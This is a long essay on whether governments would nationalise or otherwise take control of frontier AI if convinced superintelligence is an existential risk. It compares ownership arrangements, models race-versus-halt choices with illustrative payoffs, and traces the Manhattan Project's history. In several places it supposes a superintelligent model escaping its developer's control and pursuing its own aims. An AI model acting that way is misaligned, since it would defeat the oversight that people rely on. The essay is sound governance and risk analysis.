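# Would governments nationalise frontier AI if they came to see superintelligence as an existential risk?

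## What the prediction says and what nationalisation would mean

Some writers on AI predict that governments will take control of the most advanced AI development once they become convinced that superintelligence is an existential risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if prominent scientists came to think superintelligence might be close, intelligence agencies would start watching the field and any project far enough along could be "promptly nationalized". Carrigan reprints the passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build general AI.

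Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches people across that range. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A financial crash, or even a large war, would ordinarily fall short of that. The worry about superintelligence is that its makers could permanently lose control of it.

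A handful of private companies, most of them American, build frontier AI. The leading releases covered in Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Private capital pays for nearly all of this work. In mid-2025, according to Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Google's parent Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, with a few holders keeping the controlling stakes, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI relied on private investors. Anthropic has since turned to the stock market too, with a share offering that Zvi mentions in the same newsletter. Bostrom knew of no publicly visible frontier project run by a national government.

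### Who owns the developer, and who decides

Nationalisation in the strict sense moves a company, its assets or a whole activity into state ownership. Federalisation brings an activity under the direction of the national government, whether or not the government owns any of it. Soft nationalisation gradually increases state control through rules, contracts, vetoes and shareholdings, without full ownership.

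People who disagree about whether nationalisation is coming often mean different things by it. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize OpenAI or Anthropic. But he counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the project he describes "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization".

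Asking separately who owns the developer and who decides what it builds and releases clears up much of the confusion. The American arms industry shows that the answers can be very different. Investors own Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the US government typically holds no direct stake in either. But the government still has leverage over both firms. It is their main customer, and Bostrom notes that it also issues the security clearances, restricts what the firms may share with foreigners, and stations its own employees at their plants.

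| Arrangement | Who owns the developer | Who decides what it builds and releases |
|---|---|---|
| Information duties | Private investors | The company; officials learn what it is doing |
| Approval before release | Private investors | The company proposes, the state can refuse |
| Compulsory contract | Private investors | The state, for the work under the contract |
| Minority shareholding | Mostly private investors, partly the state | The company, unless the state's shares carry special powers |
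| State-directed consortium | Private investors, perhaps jointly with the state | The state sets the aims, the companies do the work |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | The state owns the plant; the operating firm stays private | The state, with daily management left to the contractor |
| Full ownership | The state | The state |

Information duties and approval both leave ownership unchanged, but only approval lets officials block a model that does badly in tests. Companies proposed one of each in mid-2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block the deployment of a model, while Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was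 suggesting that the government should have authority to block training too, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. That is a large power, but it would only let officials refuse a model, not order the company to build a different one.

A compulsory contract gives the state that positive power without giving it any shares. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president require firms to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president could also use the act to direct the distribution of essential supplies, and that if the government's own project took up the necessary computing power, nobody outside it could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the companies would no longer choose their most important work.

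A minority shareholding does the reverse, giving the state a financial stake without control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its equity, and Washington already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Kalash favours stakes of this kind, but wants a separate public fund to hold them, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over what the models produce. A state that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI on those terms would collect 5 per cent of any dividend and decide nothing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Donald Trump spoke warmly of partial government ownership in June 2026, and such remarks are easy to mistake for signs of the predicted takeover. However, a "golden share" gives its holder a veto over major decisions, however small the holding, so a state that held one would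 also gain some control.

Aschenbrenner expected a consortium, and in Situational Awareness he imagined the leading laboratories agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to merge into a joint venture with the big cloud-computing firms and the government. Its relationship to the Department of Defense would be like Boeing's. He conceded in a footnote that this would leave far more in private hands than is the case with nuclear weapons, where private firms make components but may never possess an assembled weapon. Several states could also own a developer together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model on the organisation that governments set up to own a global satellite network, in which member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to what they invested and used.

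At the far end of the table, the state owns physical assets. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state pays for the site and machinery and hires a private firm to run them, as the United States did for much of its wartime atomic bomb programme. Under full ownership, the state owns the developer itself, including its staff contracts.

The prediction is about control, so whether it has come true depends on how much of frontier development the state directs. A compulsory contract covering frontier development as a whole would count, as would a state-directed consortium, even if no shares changed hands. Requirements to share information and passive shareholdings would not. Approval before release is harder to classify, because a government that could veto every large training run would have a great deal of influence over the field. It still seems better to call this regulation,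 since aircraft makers and drug companies also need official approval for their products and are rarely described as nationalised. Under a looser standard that counted every subsidy and export control, the prediction would have come true before most officials had considered superintelligence, so it would no longer be a prediction about what they would do if convinced of the risk.

The restricted release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, shows why the standard matters. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* presents the release as a precedent for state control, since Anthropic had accepted that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The release is a fair precedent for that reasoning, but Anthropic itself chose to limit the model to selected partners and kept the power to make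 that decision.

Prohibition belongs on neither scale, because a government can forbid the development of superintelligence without owning or directing a developer. In his 2014 passage, as Carrigan reprints it, Bostrom distinguishes a project that a state takes over from civilian work that authorities might have "regulated or outlawed". He also points to a practical difference, which is that a state can take over the leading project by watching a few well-funded groups but has to find the small ones too if it wants to stop all such work. The prediction would come true if a government ran its own project and banned everyone else's, but a ban that also bound the government would count against it.

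### Two conditions

For the predicted takeover to happen, officials have to believe in the danger in time, and that belief has to lead them to take control. If B stands for timely belief and T for a takeover, the chance that both occur is

P(B and T) = P(B) × P(T | B),

where the last term is the chance of a takeover given the belief. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each factor is one half. Then a takeover that follows from belief in the danger happens one time in four, which is a good deal less than either number suggests on its own.

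In 2014 Bostrom asked whether authorities would foresee an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvements in which AI systems help to build better ones. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, treated it as certain that the government would recognise what was coming, but left the date open. He thought this might happen a couple of years before the explosion, or in the middle of it, after foreign spies had already stolen the crucial secrets. A takeover that late would make his forecast correct but might do nothing about the risk, if the system had already escaped human control. So officials' beliefs matter most while the evidence is still open to dispute, before an accident or attack has settled the matter for everyone.

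A government could also take over AI companies without seeing superintelligence as an existential risk. Bostrom suggests that firms would make a tempting political target if they had enormous windfall profits, employed few people and were blamed for mass unemployment. Similarly, in the reported talks about a stake in OpenAI, the stake was offered as a way for citizens to share in the gains. State ownership for such reasons would be little evidence of how governments respond to existential risk.

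### Danger and advantage

"Taking superintelligence seriously" can mean believing that it endangers everyone, including its owner, or that it would give its owner decisive power over everyone else. Bostrom calls this power a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading group participant, drawing on Bostrom's book, defined it as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

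An official who sees superintelligence mainly as a weapon has reason to want a state project, which could build it quickly, guard it closely and keep it from rivals. A state project is much less useful to an official who mainly fears that no one can control the system, because changing the owner does not make it controllable. Slowing, limiting or banning the work would address that fear more directly, preferably with other countries doing the same. Bostrom similarly writes that even rival powers might consider slowing down on their own if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race carried an extreme existential risk.

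Many officials would presumably hold both beliefs, which makes their response hard to predict. Someone who thinks the technology is deadly, but that China will build it regardless, may want a government project to build it more carefully and still come first. Someone with the same fears but more faith in treaties may want a joint halt. They agree about the danger but favour different policies because they expect China to act differently.

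The best-known statements of the prediction rely more on advantage than their reputation suggests. In Bostrom's passage, the state nationalises a project because it shows progress, whereas elites' acceptance that the risk is serious leads to regulation or outlawing. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives loss of control as one reason for a government project, but it puts more emphasis on a decisive military technology, Chinese espionage and keeping command of such a weapon away from chief executives. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might set up a national effort, also starts with espionage, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. These texts don't refute the claim that fear of extinction would lead to a takeover, but they support it less than one might expect from the number of people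 forecasting an "AI Manhattan Project".

The companies' own warnings fit the pattern. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders responded to the danger by calling for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. But companies have an obvious interest in avoiding expropriation, so their preference for limits is a poor guide to what a frightened government would choose.

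### What the evidence can show

Nobody has yet observed how a government acts once it is convinced that superintelligence threatens everyone. All the evidence therefore comes from partial analogies, and it usually bears much more on one of the two conditions than on the other.

Theoretical argument can establish what reasons a government convinced of the risk would have to nationalise, but not how a particular president would weigh them against cost, ideology or shareholders' objections. The atomic bomb shows that the United States can move a technology from university laboratories into a vast state programme. But it is a single case from a world war, and the programme was driven largely by fear that an enemy would get the weapon first. State takeovers of railways, banks and other industries supply more cases. People remember these takeovers and forget the emergencies in which firms stayed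 private, so estimating how likely a takeover is requires comparing the two.

Governments' responses to early warnings of pandemics or climate change help us judge whether they would recognise a risk in time, but hardly help us predict what a convinced government would do with an AI company. Law and practical capacity limit what a government could do. Officials might want a takeover but not attempt one if the state could not run a frontier laboratory without losing the people who make it work. However, a legal power that has existed since 1950 does not show that anyone intends to use it for such a takeover.

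Policy exercises come closest to the predicted situation because participants act as if the danger has arrived. But they know that no real company, voter or rival state will respond to their decisions. Forecasts and opinion polls have a similar weakness, and polls also measure what the public would accept, which may differ from what officials would do.

Governments had made real choices about AI by late 2026, but officials made them without being convinced in the sense the prediction requires, or at least without showing that they were. A government that leaves AI in private hands while it doubts the danger does not disprove a claim about what it would do if it stopped doubting. But if a takeover is the only accepted sign of real belief, nothing a government does could count against the prediction. A fair test therefore needs signs of belief that do not depend on whether a takeover happens,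 such as intelligence assessments, budgets, or statements that harm the speaker politically.

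## Why a convinced government might take control, and why it might not

Bostrom's passage of 2014 is more of an outline than an argument. It allows for both a takeover and restrictions on civilian work, but doesn't explain why officials would choose one response over the other. Aschenbrenner gave reasons ten years later, though only for a takeover. Taken together, their texts support an argument with six premises:

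1. Leading scientists, and then officials, come to believe that superintelligence may be near.
2. Officials conclude that it will decide who holds military power, that it could destroy humanity, or both.
3. Private companies cannot protect it from foreign spies, and their chief executives should not command something so powerful.
4. Competition pushes companies to take risks with safety, and regulation is too slow to stop them.
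5. A government project would do better on security, command and safety.
6. Rival states will carry on regardless, so stopping is not a safe alternative.

A government that accepted all six would have good reason to take control, if it had the legal power and the competence to do so. A government that believed superintelligence was near and deadly, but thought regulation could keep up or a treaty could hold, would have reason to do something else.

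In the passage, which Carrigan reprints at length, Bostrom attributes the agencies' apparent lack of interest to a general belief that superintelligence was nowhere in sight. He expected AI research to be harder to monitor than work that needs a lot of expensive equipment, because it required only a personal computer, or pen and paper for some of the theory. Even so, he thought it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in the field. His point about equipment no longer holds for frontier AI, which depends on enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think other states could easily observe the construction that a superintelligence project would require. If so, the developer's own government should have little trouble observing it. This helps officials who want to take over the leading project.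 It is probably even more helpful to those who want to stop every project, because Bostrom thought that was harder.

Carrigan criticises Bostrom as politically naive for assuming that technology firms weren't already closely tied to the national security state. If they are, officials may have less to gain from a formal takeover, since they can already get some of what they want by asking.

### Aschenbrenner's reasons for a government project

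Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft is almost enough reason on its own for a government to take control. In Situational Awareness he argues that a private company probably could not keep a superintelligent model from Chinese intelligence if stealing it became China's top priority. Protecting it would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work inside sealed government facilities and physical defence of the data centres, and only a state can supply some of these. Theft would also undo the developer's safety work, because the thief would choose the precautions for the stolen copy.

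He also objects to private command. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal, and thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. He would rather trust the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, checks that have long restrained the state's use of its existing weapons.

On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that competing firms can't easily slow down. A leading company may want to spend a few months making its systems controllable, but it loses its lead if the others don't wait. He thinks regulation, the usual remedy because it binds all competitors equally, would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He imagines a moment when the safety measurements have become ambiguous and intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Someone must then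 decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, a decision no rulebook can settle.

The example is more persuasive about speed than about who should run the laboratory. A government could give an official emergency powers over a private company without taking charge of its research. Aschenbrenner also admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and he only thinks that start-ups would be worse.

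Finally, he wants the United States to build superintelligence before China does. A government project would pool Western researchers and chips, and Washington would then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Private companies could return to civilian uses once the worst danger had passed, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology in the 707 airliner. In this plan, the limits on other countries come after the United States has built superintelligence. That order makes sense to an official who fears China, but it would alarm one who fears that nobody, including the United States, can control the technology.

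Aschenbrenner expected a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, a period that has now begun, with officials asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman note that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had already recommended such a programme in November 2024. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see possible early stages of the intelligence explosion in the work that AI coding agents now do for AI engineers. There is less sign of the sombre mood. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to do so, which sounds more confident than alarmed.

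The project Aschenbrenner forecast, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster, had not publicly appeared by November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still releasing competing models. But his forecast runs into 2028, so it hasn't failed yet.

### Control without a takeover

A worried government could also take control one step at a time. It could impose security rules to prevent theft, make companies vet their customers to keep models from helping terrorists, and ration computing power to prevent reckless training runs. Each of these would be far cheaper than buying some of the world's largest companies, and far easier than separating a laboratory from a firm such as Google that has built it into the rest of its business. Politicians who credit private competition with America's lead would also hesitate to end that competition. On this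 view, the state would take ownership only as a last resort. It would probably spend several years on lesser measures while officials slowly came to share the researchers' worries.

This seems to describe a moderately worried government well, but a convinced one less well. The obstacles are mostly money, law and political habit, and a government that expected extinction would be unlikely to let a fall in share prices stop it. The steps also take time, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months. Still, even a convinced government would need a reason to want ownership as well as control. If it can already halt a training run and station inspectors on site, buying the shares would mainly bring it profits and lawsuits.

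The two predictions are also closer than they look. If gradual control reached the point where officials directed what the laboratories build, it would fulfil the prediction that a convinced government would take control. It would contradict that prediction only if it stopped earlier, when officials could only veto the laboratories' plans.

The history of other technologies gives another reason to doubt that governments would take control. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but the United States never had to gather its electrical engineers at a secret site. It buys general products from an open industry and adds the secret parts at the end. An enemy with electricity and jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who know how. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.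 If AI models are general products that become useful to an army only after it adds its own data, software and equipment, the government can leave the models to companies and guard what the army adds.

How well this comparison holds depends on how much work an army would have to do before it could use the AI in a war. A chatbot would need a lot, but a system that could invent the weapon, write its software and plan the campaign would need very little, and a thief who copied it would have most of its military value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, which no jet engine could do.

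The comparison with electricity and steel is weaker still when the concern is loss of control. Unlike electricity, a superintelligent model might escape its developer's control and pursue aims of its own. It could become dangerous while a company is training or testing it, long before the military receives a weapon, and guarding the last stages of production would not prevent that. The history of electricity and steel is therefore evidence against a takeover for military advantage, but very weak evidence about what a government would do if it feared the models themselves.

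### An agreed halt

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence also give the United States a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If those assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project finished. If Chinese spies could copy the work, China would have less need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

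The same assumption makes it harder to keep control of the system. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave the least time to find methods of control that still work. Even if the project avoided both war and loss of control, a handful of people in the American government would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. Aschenbrenner's fear of a coup by a chief executive applies to them too.

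A rational state might build superintelligence even if it saw the risk as existential. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States develops superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it if the United States doesn't. They regard a Chinese victory as just as bad as losing control, so they build it, even though they believe they may be endangering everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues also think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the wartime physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

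Such officials would behave differently if they expected China to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, but would rather race than be the only one waiting. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that waited gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is better when

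10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/9.

On these numbers, a state should show restraint even if it thinks the other will probably cheat. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone, and the two sides of this debate disagree about how good it would be to win. An official who thinks that racing alone would bring safe and permanent dominance might put the value at 15. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so even full trust that the other side will show restraint doesn't remove the reason to race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

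Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model that disagreement formally in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state tries to overtake it. If the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

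In the model, a government is also more likely to pause if it has a greater fear of losing control, and more likely to race if it is more confident that someone can build superintelligence. A government that became convinced of both might do either. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also treats each state as a single player, so a state that races could be relying on private companies just as well as on a national project.

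Whether a halt could hold depends largely on whether each side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would need visible data centres, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could fill some of the gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues are doubtful because militaries want the capabilities that a halt would forbid, and a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't easily show whether the machines inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

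Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three other futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and think the present course is likely to lead to human extinction. They want governments first to build an "off switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and then to use it for a moratorium that might last decades. The first alternative is a national project, in which the US government races to build superintelligence and establish control over AI globally. The second is a light-touch future that resembles the present. In the third, rival powers keep each other's AI in check by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows.

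| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who both favour a halt, give a national project and light-touch regulation the same rating on loss of control. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements. Barnett and Scher credit a national project with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but not with keeping the models themselves under control. If they are right, a government that nationalised AI out of fear of extinction would have chosen the wrong remedy.

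Governments sometimes choose the wrong remedy, and Barnett and Scher don't predict a halt. They say the political will for one was lacking in 2025. They also expect the light-touch approach to break down, because private systems that could help create weapons of mass destruction would force governments to get more involved. They therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about the pressure on officials, but leave open what officials would do in response. They suggest that a government might start a national project, discover how dangerous it is, and then turn to a halt.

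### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think other powers would disable a government project before it could finish. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with espionage. It could then secretly tamper with training runs, launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and, in the extreme, fire missiles at the data centres. They picture an American Manhattan Project for AI as a desert compound that satellites could easily find, with many Chinese nationals among its top researchers. Data centres would take three to five times as long to build underground, and saboteurs could still reach them. A government that expected such sabotage might decide not to start the project.

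However, China would have much the same motive to sabotage a private company on the verge of superintelligence, and companies have no air defences. Fear of sabotage could therefore drive a laboratory towards the government, and Aschenbrenner lists protection from attack among his reasons for a state project. The threat of sabotage is a stronger argument against an openly declared bid for dominance, which would presumably alarm Beijing earlier than a commercial product would. That gives Washington as much reason to hide or rename its project as to forgo one.

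Barnett and Scher point out that the stand-off also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists out, but open enough for rival powers to track their progress and strike in time. If the US government locked down its laboratories as tightly as Aschenbrenner wants, China would no longer be able to track their progress and might decide to strike while it still could.

### A worked example

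A small calculation shows how these disagreements interact. The figures are purely illustrative. Suppose officials put the cost of losing control of superintelligence at 100, and the cost of a rival's victory at 40, where victory means that the rival builds superintelligence and keeps it under control. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the expected cost of a policy is

100 × P(loss of control) + 40 × P(rival's victory).

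| Policy | Chance of losing control | Chance of a rival's victory | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private development | 20% | 10% | 24 |
| State project | 15% | 10% | 19 |
| Unverified ban | 15% | 60% | 39 |
| Verified ban | 2% | 5% | 4 |

Under the unverified ban, the home country stops and the rival carries on, so the remaining risk of losing control comes from the rival's work.

The state project has an expected loss of 19, against 24 for private development, and the whole difference comes from the assumption that the state is safer. If it is no safer than the firms, both policies have an expected loss of 24. Regulation could also wipe out the advantage. If a power to block dangerous training runs brought the companies' own risk down to 15 per cent, private development would also have an expected loss of 19, and the state would not have to run a laboratory. A small risk of war could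 remove the advantage too, since an extra 5 per cent chance of a war with a loss of 100 would raise the state project's total from 19 to 24.

A takeover can make sense to officials who care mainly about beating the rival, even if it does nothing to make superintelligence controllable. If a state project were no safer than the companies but worked faster, cutting the rival's chance of victory from 10 per cent to 5, its expected harm would be 22, against 24 for private development. If the officials thought a rival's victory as bad as losing control, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, the figures would be 25 and 30.

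The verified ban has by far the lowest loss in the table, so a convinced government would choose a state project only if it thought such a ban was out of reach. It could prefer a ban without being certain that the other side would comply. Suppose the loss from a ban is 4 if the other side complies and 39 if it cheats, and let *q* be the chance that it complies. The expected loss is 4*q* + 39(1 − *q*), which falls below the state project's 19 once *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent. This threshold is far higher than the one in nine from Katzke and Futerman's game, but well short of perfect verification.

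Beliefs about China can change the answer even without inspectors. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If American officials agreed, they might estimate that an unverified ban carries a 5 per cent risk of losing control and a 20 per cent risk of a rival's victory. The ban's expected loss would then be 13, lower than the state project's. So the argument for a takeover rests mostly on two of its premises, that a state would manage the danger better than regulated companies and that rivals would not stop. Neither follows from the belief that superintelligence is near and could kill everyone.

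Greater fear of losing control widens the gap between a state project and a verified ban. If the harm assigned to losing control rises from 100 points to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the total harm is 204 points for private development, 174 for an unverified ban, 154 for a state project and 22 for a verified ban. The government then has a far stronger reason to stop companies from carrying on as before, and even an unverified ban becomes better than leaving them alone. But a state project is now 132 points worse than a verified ban, up from 15.

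## The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Nobody knows how officials would weigh the risk of losing control of superintelligence against the risk of letting a rival have it. There is a record, though, of what scientists told officials about the atomic bomb, what the officials believed and how much they spent. A few refugee physicists warned the US government in 1939, and by 1942 it was running the Manhattan Project, the vast secret programme that built the bomb. Aschenbrenner models his government project on it, and the commission that proposed an AGI programme to Congress in 2024 used its name.

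### A warning and $6,000

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei could break in two when neutrons struck them. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard heard about this process, called fission, the following month. If each splitting nucleus released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which would be a bomb if unchecked. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalls wanting to find out whether fission released neutrons, and to get laboratories in America, Britain and France to keep the answer from the Germans. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented some radium and detected the neutrons at Columbia University on 3 March 1939.

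Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia, dismissed the idea of secrecy with "Nuts". He called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi did so by playing the danger down while he himself assumed the worst. The attempt at secrecy collapsed when Frédéric Joliot, working in Paris, published the finding.

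Scientists had already approached the Army and Navy, which gave no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. In July 1939 Szilard began to worry that Belgium might unwittingly sell Germany uranium from the Congo, so he went to Albert Einstein. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt followed in August, but Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, did not brief him on it until October. As Gosling (1999) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt was noncommittal on 11 October and worried about the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next day. An Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October.

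The committee soon recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for Fermi's and Szilard's experiments. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the first $6,000 came from the Army and Navy, and that the committee's chairman reported it to the White House on 20 February 1940. Szilard had wanted official recognition rather than money, and says that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on the chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940. The Nuclear Museum notes that the committee began to work faster that April in response to news of a large German research programme.

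Even then, officials worried more about embarrassment than about Germany. The chairman dissolved a technical subcommittee that included Szilard and Fermi because Congress might investigate if the government relied on recent immigrants, spent half a million dollars, and got no chain reaction. Szilard thought this delayed the American work by six months. But the officials had some reason for doubt, since Fermi himself saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

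### A plan, and then an army

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt to set up a national committee for defence research, with uranium among its subjects. Bush immediately stopped further publication on uranium, long before anyone had decided to build a weapon. He was more cautious about the bomb itself, and wanted evidence that the research would be useful in the coming war. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, did not provide it. According to the first, a bomb would not be ready until some time after 1944.

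A draft report from the MAUD Committee, which Britain had set up to study nuclear weapons, changed Bush's mind later that July. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb light enough for existing aircraft to carry could be ready in about two years. Its scientists also described roughly how to make the bomb, going further than Einstein, who had told Roosevelt that one was conceivable. Gosling treats the draft as the turning point in the American effort.

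Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible but not to start production without asking again. A third American review largely confirmed the British results in November, and Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. Gosling thinks no single decision created the project, although writers often place the decision to build the bomb in late 1941. The commitments grew step by step, and most of the pieces were in place by January 1942.

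Production needed builders and secrecy, so Bush handed most of the work to the Army Corps of Engineers. The project's first Army commander knew nothing about nuclear physics and hesitated over buying an excellent site in Tennessee. Leslie Groves, who replaced him in September, secured it within two days. Groves then appealed to the chemical company DuPont on patriotic grounds. DuPont's managers thought they were unlikely to mass-produce plutonium, the other possible bomb material, by 1945, but they took the job. On 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction, Groves told them to start design and construction. Roosevelt approved $500 million for full-scale plants on 28 December.

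| Date | Step | Time since previous step | What decision-makers believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | Szilard sees the danger | | Officials had not heard of it |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the uranium committee | 9 months | Germany must not get a bomb first, if one was possible |
| February 1940 | First $6,000 | 4 months | A chain reaction was worth testing; a bomb was doubtful |
| July 1941 | MAUD draft reaches Bush | 17 months | A bomb might be ready during the war |
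| October 1941 | Roosevelt orders faster research | 3 months | A bomb looked feasible, at uncertain cost |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves the November findings | 3 months | The country was at war and Germany might be ahead |
| September 1942 | Groves takes command | 8 months | Speed mattered more than normal engineering caution |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | 3 months | Bombs were possible in early 1945 |
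| August 1946 | Congress creates a state monopoly | 3 years 7 months | The bomb worked, and its secrets needed guarding |
| August 1954 | Congress loosens the monopoly | 8 years | The Soviet Union had the bomb, and civilian power looked promising |

The US government approved full-scale plants nearly four years after Szilard raised the alarm, and the first test came two and a half years later. Progress before the war was slowest during the 17 months when officials had a warning and a small budget but no credible design. If a government took as long to act on superintelligence, it would need a persuasive warning years before the system existed.

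### The cost

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts Manhattan Project spending in the peak year at 0.4 per cent of GDP and about 1 per cent of federal spending. The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. That was about fifteen times the $148 million or so that planners had originally expected to spend by 1944.

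The war made this easier to afford. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, about 0.6 per cent of the $3.3 trillion the United States spent on the war. Spending on the Apollo moon programme also peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, but that was 2.2 per cent of a peacetime federal budget.

The war also silenced potential critics. Stine cites Groves's account of how the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unconditional funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

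### The monopoly of 1946

The United States had no nuclear industry to take over, so during the war the government mostly built new plants and hired companies to run them. Before 1940, university scientists had done most American fission research with money from private foundations.

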